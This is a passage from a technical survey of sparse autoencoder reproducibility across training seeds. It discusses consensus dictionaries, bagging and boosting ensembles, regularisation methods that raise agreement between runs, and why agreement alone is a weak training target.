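Aligning nine runs with one another takes 36 assignments, as many as Paulo and Belrose solved for decoder directions. The single-entry flips would be impractical, though, because 16,384 features and a million tokens give a matrix of 16 billion entries, and testing each flip means comparing the new matrix with every run. Repeating steps 3 to 5 with the latest estimate as the baseline takes less computation. The average loss never rises from one round to the next, although the search may stop before it reaches the best consensus.

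Decoder directions can be averaged too. Suppose each run's version of a feature has a cosine of $c$ with the true direction, and the errors are unrelated across runs. The average of $R$ matched directions then has a cosine with the true direction of about

$$\frac{c\sqrt{R}}{\sqrt{1 + (R-1)c^2}} ,$$

which is 0.99 for nine runs with $c = 0.9$. But averaging removes only errors that differ between runs, so a direction that absorption distorts in the same way every time stays distorted.

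The comparison with Bayesian statistics does not extend to what the frequencies mean. Because MCMC samples follow the posterior distribution, the share of samples in which a patient has a disease estimates the probability that the patient has it, given the model and the data. An SAE run ends near a local optimum, where no small change to the weights would lower the loss. How often runs end at a particular optimum depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm, as well as the data. If training reaches the best dictionary from only 10% of starting points, features found only in that dictionary will appear in about 10% of runs, however strongly the data support them.

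A consensus over seeds is therefore best understood as a prediction of what the next run will learn. How often a feature reappears estimates the chance that the same training method would find it again, not the probability that it is real. The true features in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while a wrong direction would always reappear if absorption produced it in every run.

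### Pooling and ensembling trained SAEs

To build their combined dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several GPT-2 SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They calculated how often each remaining feature reappeared in the source runs, used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens. Each source SAE had been trained on a billion tokens.

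The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. But features sampled from the pool regardless of reproducibility did almost as well as the most reproducible ones, so explained variance is a poor measure of how much selecting for reproducibility helped.

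Results on other tests were mixed. The score for automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the score for detecting a concept from a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores fell slightly on two tests that remove features and measure the effect on a classifier, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

Some features became less reproducible during the extra training. In one example, every selected feature began with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but some ended well below that. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can help reconstruction. A stricter test would be to build two dictionaries from separate groups of runs and match them with each other.

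Dropping near-duplicates can also remove distinct features. In the earlier absorption example, the broad feature and the combined feature have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so only one of them would stay in the pool.

Another option is to keep everything. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, which they call naive bagging. Because each reconstruction is a sum of features, averaging $J$ of them is the same as putting all the features into one dictionary and dividing every activation by $J$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from run $j$ and $\bar{x}$ is their average, then

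$$\|x - \bar{x}\|^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|x - \hat{x}_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|\hat{x}_j - \bar{x}\|^2 .$$

The last term measures how much the reconstructions differ from one another. Bagging reduces the error only to the extent that they differ, so combining identical runs would not reduce it.

Gadgil and colleagues' other method, boosting, trains the SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones. They compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single wide SAE that had the same total number of features and similar sparsity. Each entry below gives the explained variance, then the agreement between repeated runs.

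| Language model | One wide SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.946 / 0.372 | 0.895 / 0.745 | 0.961 / 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.987 / 0.204 | 0.929 / 0.731 | 0.998 / 0.680 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.948 / 0.268 | 0.974 / 0.633 | 0.995 / 0.583 |

The agreement score favours ensembles because it uses each feature's closest match anywhere in four other repeats. Those repeats contain four SAEs when single SAEs are compared, but 32 when ensembles of eight are compared. If a feature has an independent 10% chance of recurring in each SAE, it has a 34% chance of recurring in at least one of four and a 97% chance of recurring in at least one of 32. An ensemble can therefore score higher than the SAEs it contains even though its features are no more reproducible than theirs.

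Bagging also leaves many near-copies in the dictionary. Gadgil and colleagues tested whether removing 20 gender-related features would stop a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession. For professors and nurses, bagging scored 0.021, the wide SAE 0.047 and boosting 0.066, where a score of 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. They suggest that bagging did badly because too many similar features remained. If each gender feature recurs in all eight SAEs, 20 removals cover only two or three distinct features. Matching the runs first would make it possible to remove all copies of a feature together.

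Both methods require training eight SAEs. Bagging can train them in parallel, but boosting has to train and run them in order.

### Training SAEs to agree

Changing the training method can make runs more alike without combining them. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) ties decoder directions to cluster centres of the activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds an L2 penalty on the weights. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains features in a fixed order of importance. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every input.

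| Change | Tested on | Agreement without | Agreement with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal directions | DINOv2 | 0.54 | 0.93 | Trouble on other data |
| L2 weight penalty | Pythia-70M | under 2% shared | about 35% shared | About 90% of features die |
| Ordered features | Synthetic data | 0.57 | 0.66 | More computation |
| Sparse coding | Four models | 0.71 | 0.84 | About ten times the training time |

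The rows use different data and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The weight-penalty row counts shared live features, and the others give the average cosine similarity between matched features.

The archetypal SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, 89.3% against 89.5%. But Brzozowski and Chung attribute the agreement between its runs to the starting decoder they all share. Fel and colleagues have some evidence for the design besides this agreement. On images made from four objects each, the best single feature for an object detected it with 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with the design on text, and Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its results were not stable enough.

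The weight penalty leaves so few features alive that the number of recurring features rises only from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller increase than in their share. Jedryszek and Crook also report that adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed the model's text in the expected way 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. The 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 penalised features they sampled, because these had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures gives 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%.

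Wang and colleagues' loss averages the reconstruction error from using only the first feature, only the first two, and so on, so the most useful features should come first. They state a theorem that the best solution under this loss is the true dictionary in order of frequency, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose two true features with a cosine of 0.9 occur equally often, one at a time, and the loss gives equal weight to using one feature or both. The true dictionary has no error when both features are used, but misses half the inputs completely when only the first is used, so its average loss is 0.25. A single feature halfway between the two reconstructs every input with an error of 0.05, with or without a second feature, so the loss can favour a mixture over the true features.

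Results on language models were also mixed. On Gemma-2-2B, the early features agreed better across seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE, but agreement over the whole dictionary of 4,096 features was lower than the Matryoshka SAE's. On Pythia-70M, the advantage over one of the two Matryoshka versions lasted only for about the first 128 features.

Choi and colleagues argue that a one-pass encoder gives poor activations, which degrade the decoder's training. Their method searches for the best sparse activations on each input, recomputes their sizes without the sparsity penalty, and penalises similar directions that are active together. On synthetic data with 12,288 equally common true features, the directions learned by TopK had an average cosine of 0.18 with the true ones, close to chance, while the new method recovered the true directions almost perfectly.

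On two image models and two language models, Choi and colleagues' method had an average matched cosine of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% above the best of them. Activation agreement improved more, by 13.3% over the best design. With 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, training took 10.5 microseconds per token, compared with about 1 for TopK. Computing the activations afterwards took about 22 times as long. They have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

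### Why agreement is a poor training target

Suppose a researcher generates 16,384 random directions, gives the same list to every run, and trains only the encoders. PW-MCC and every reappearance probability would be 1, although none of the directions were learned. If the runs also shared a frozen random encoder, their firing sets would be identical and the FARO loss would be zero. Agreement measures how much the result varies between runs, so runs that are all given the same wrong dictionary agree perfectly.

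Adding a performance check may not expose the problem, because the frozen and nearly frozen decoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also preserved a language model's predictions almost as well as trained ones. If all runs shared such a decoder, they could agree closely and perform well while learning little about individual directions.

Using independent starting weights for each run would expose a dictionary that did not change during training, but high agreement can have other causes. In Fel and colleagues' tests, an older method called convex non-negative matrix factorisation reached an agreement of 0.93 but explained only 55% of the variance, while TopK reached 0.54 and explained 90%.

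Part of a dictionary can also stay close to its starting weights. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different datasets from the same seed, the features kept almost the same order, and matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.8. They suspect that the later features had barely moved from their initial weights. In their synthetic test, ordinary SAEs were more similar to one another (average cosine 0.57) than to the true features (0.48).

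Duplicate features can also raise agreement. Without the penalty on similar directions, Choi and colleagues' method reached an agreement score of 0.85 on the image model CLIP, but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. Adding the penalty left one duplicate and lowered the score to 0.78. Choosing between the two by agreement alone would therefore mean picking the dictionary in which nearly half the features are redundant.

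Agreement is more informative when training doesn't optimize for it directly. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. However, some of that correlation arises because difficult settings lower both scores. The true features also occurred independently of one another, so these data could not produce the shared errors that absorption causes.

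Mutual Feature Regularization, which Jedryszek and Crook describe as related work, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Because the training rewards agreement, agreement between SAEs trained together is not independent evidence. A fair test would be to train several groups independently from different seeds and compare SAEs across groups.
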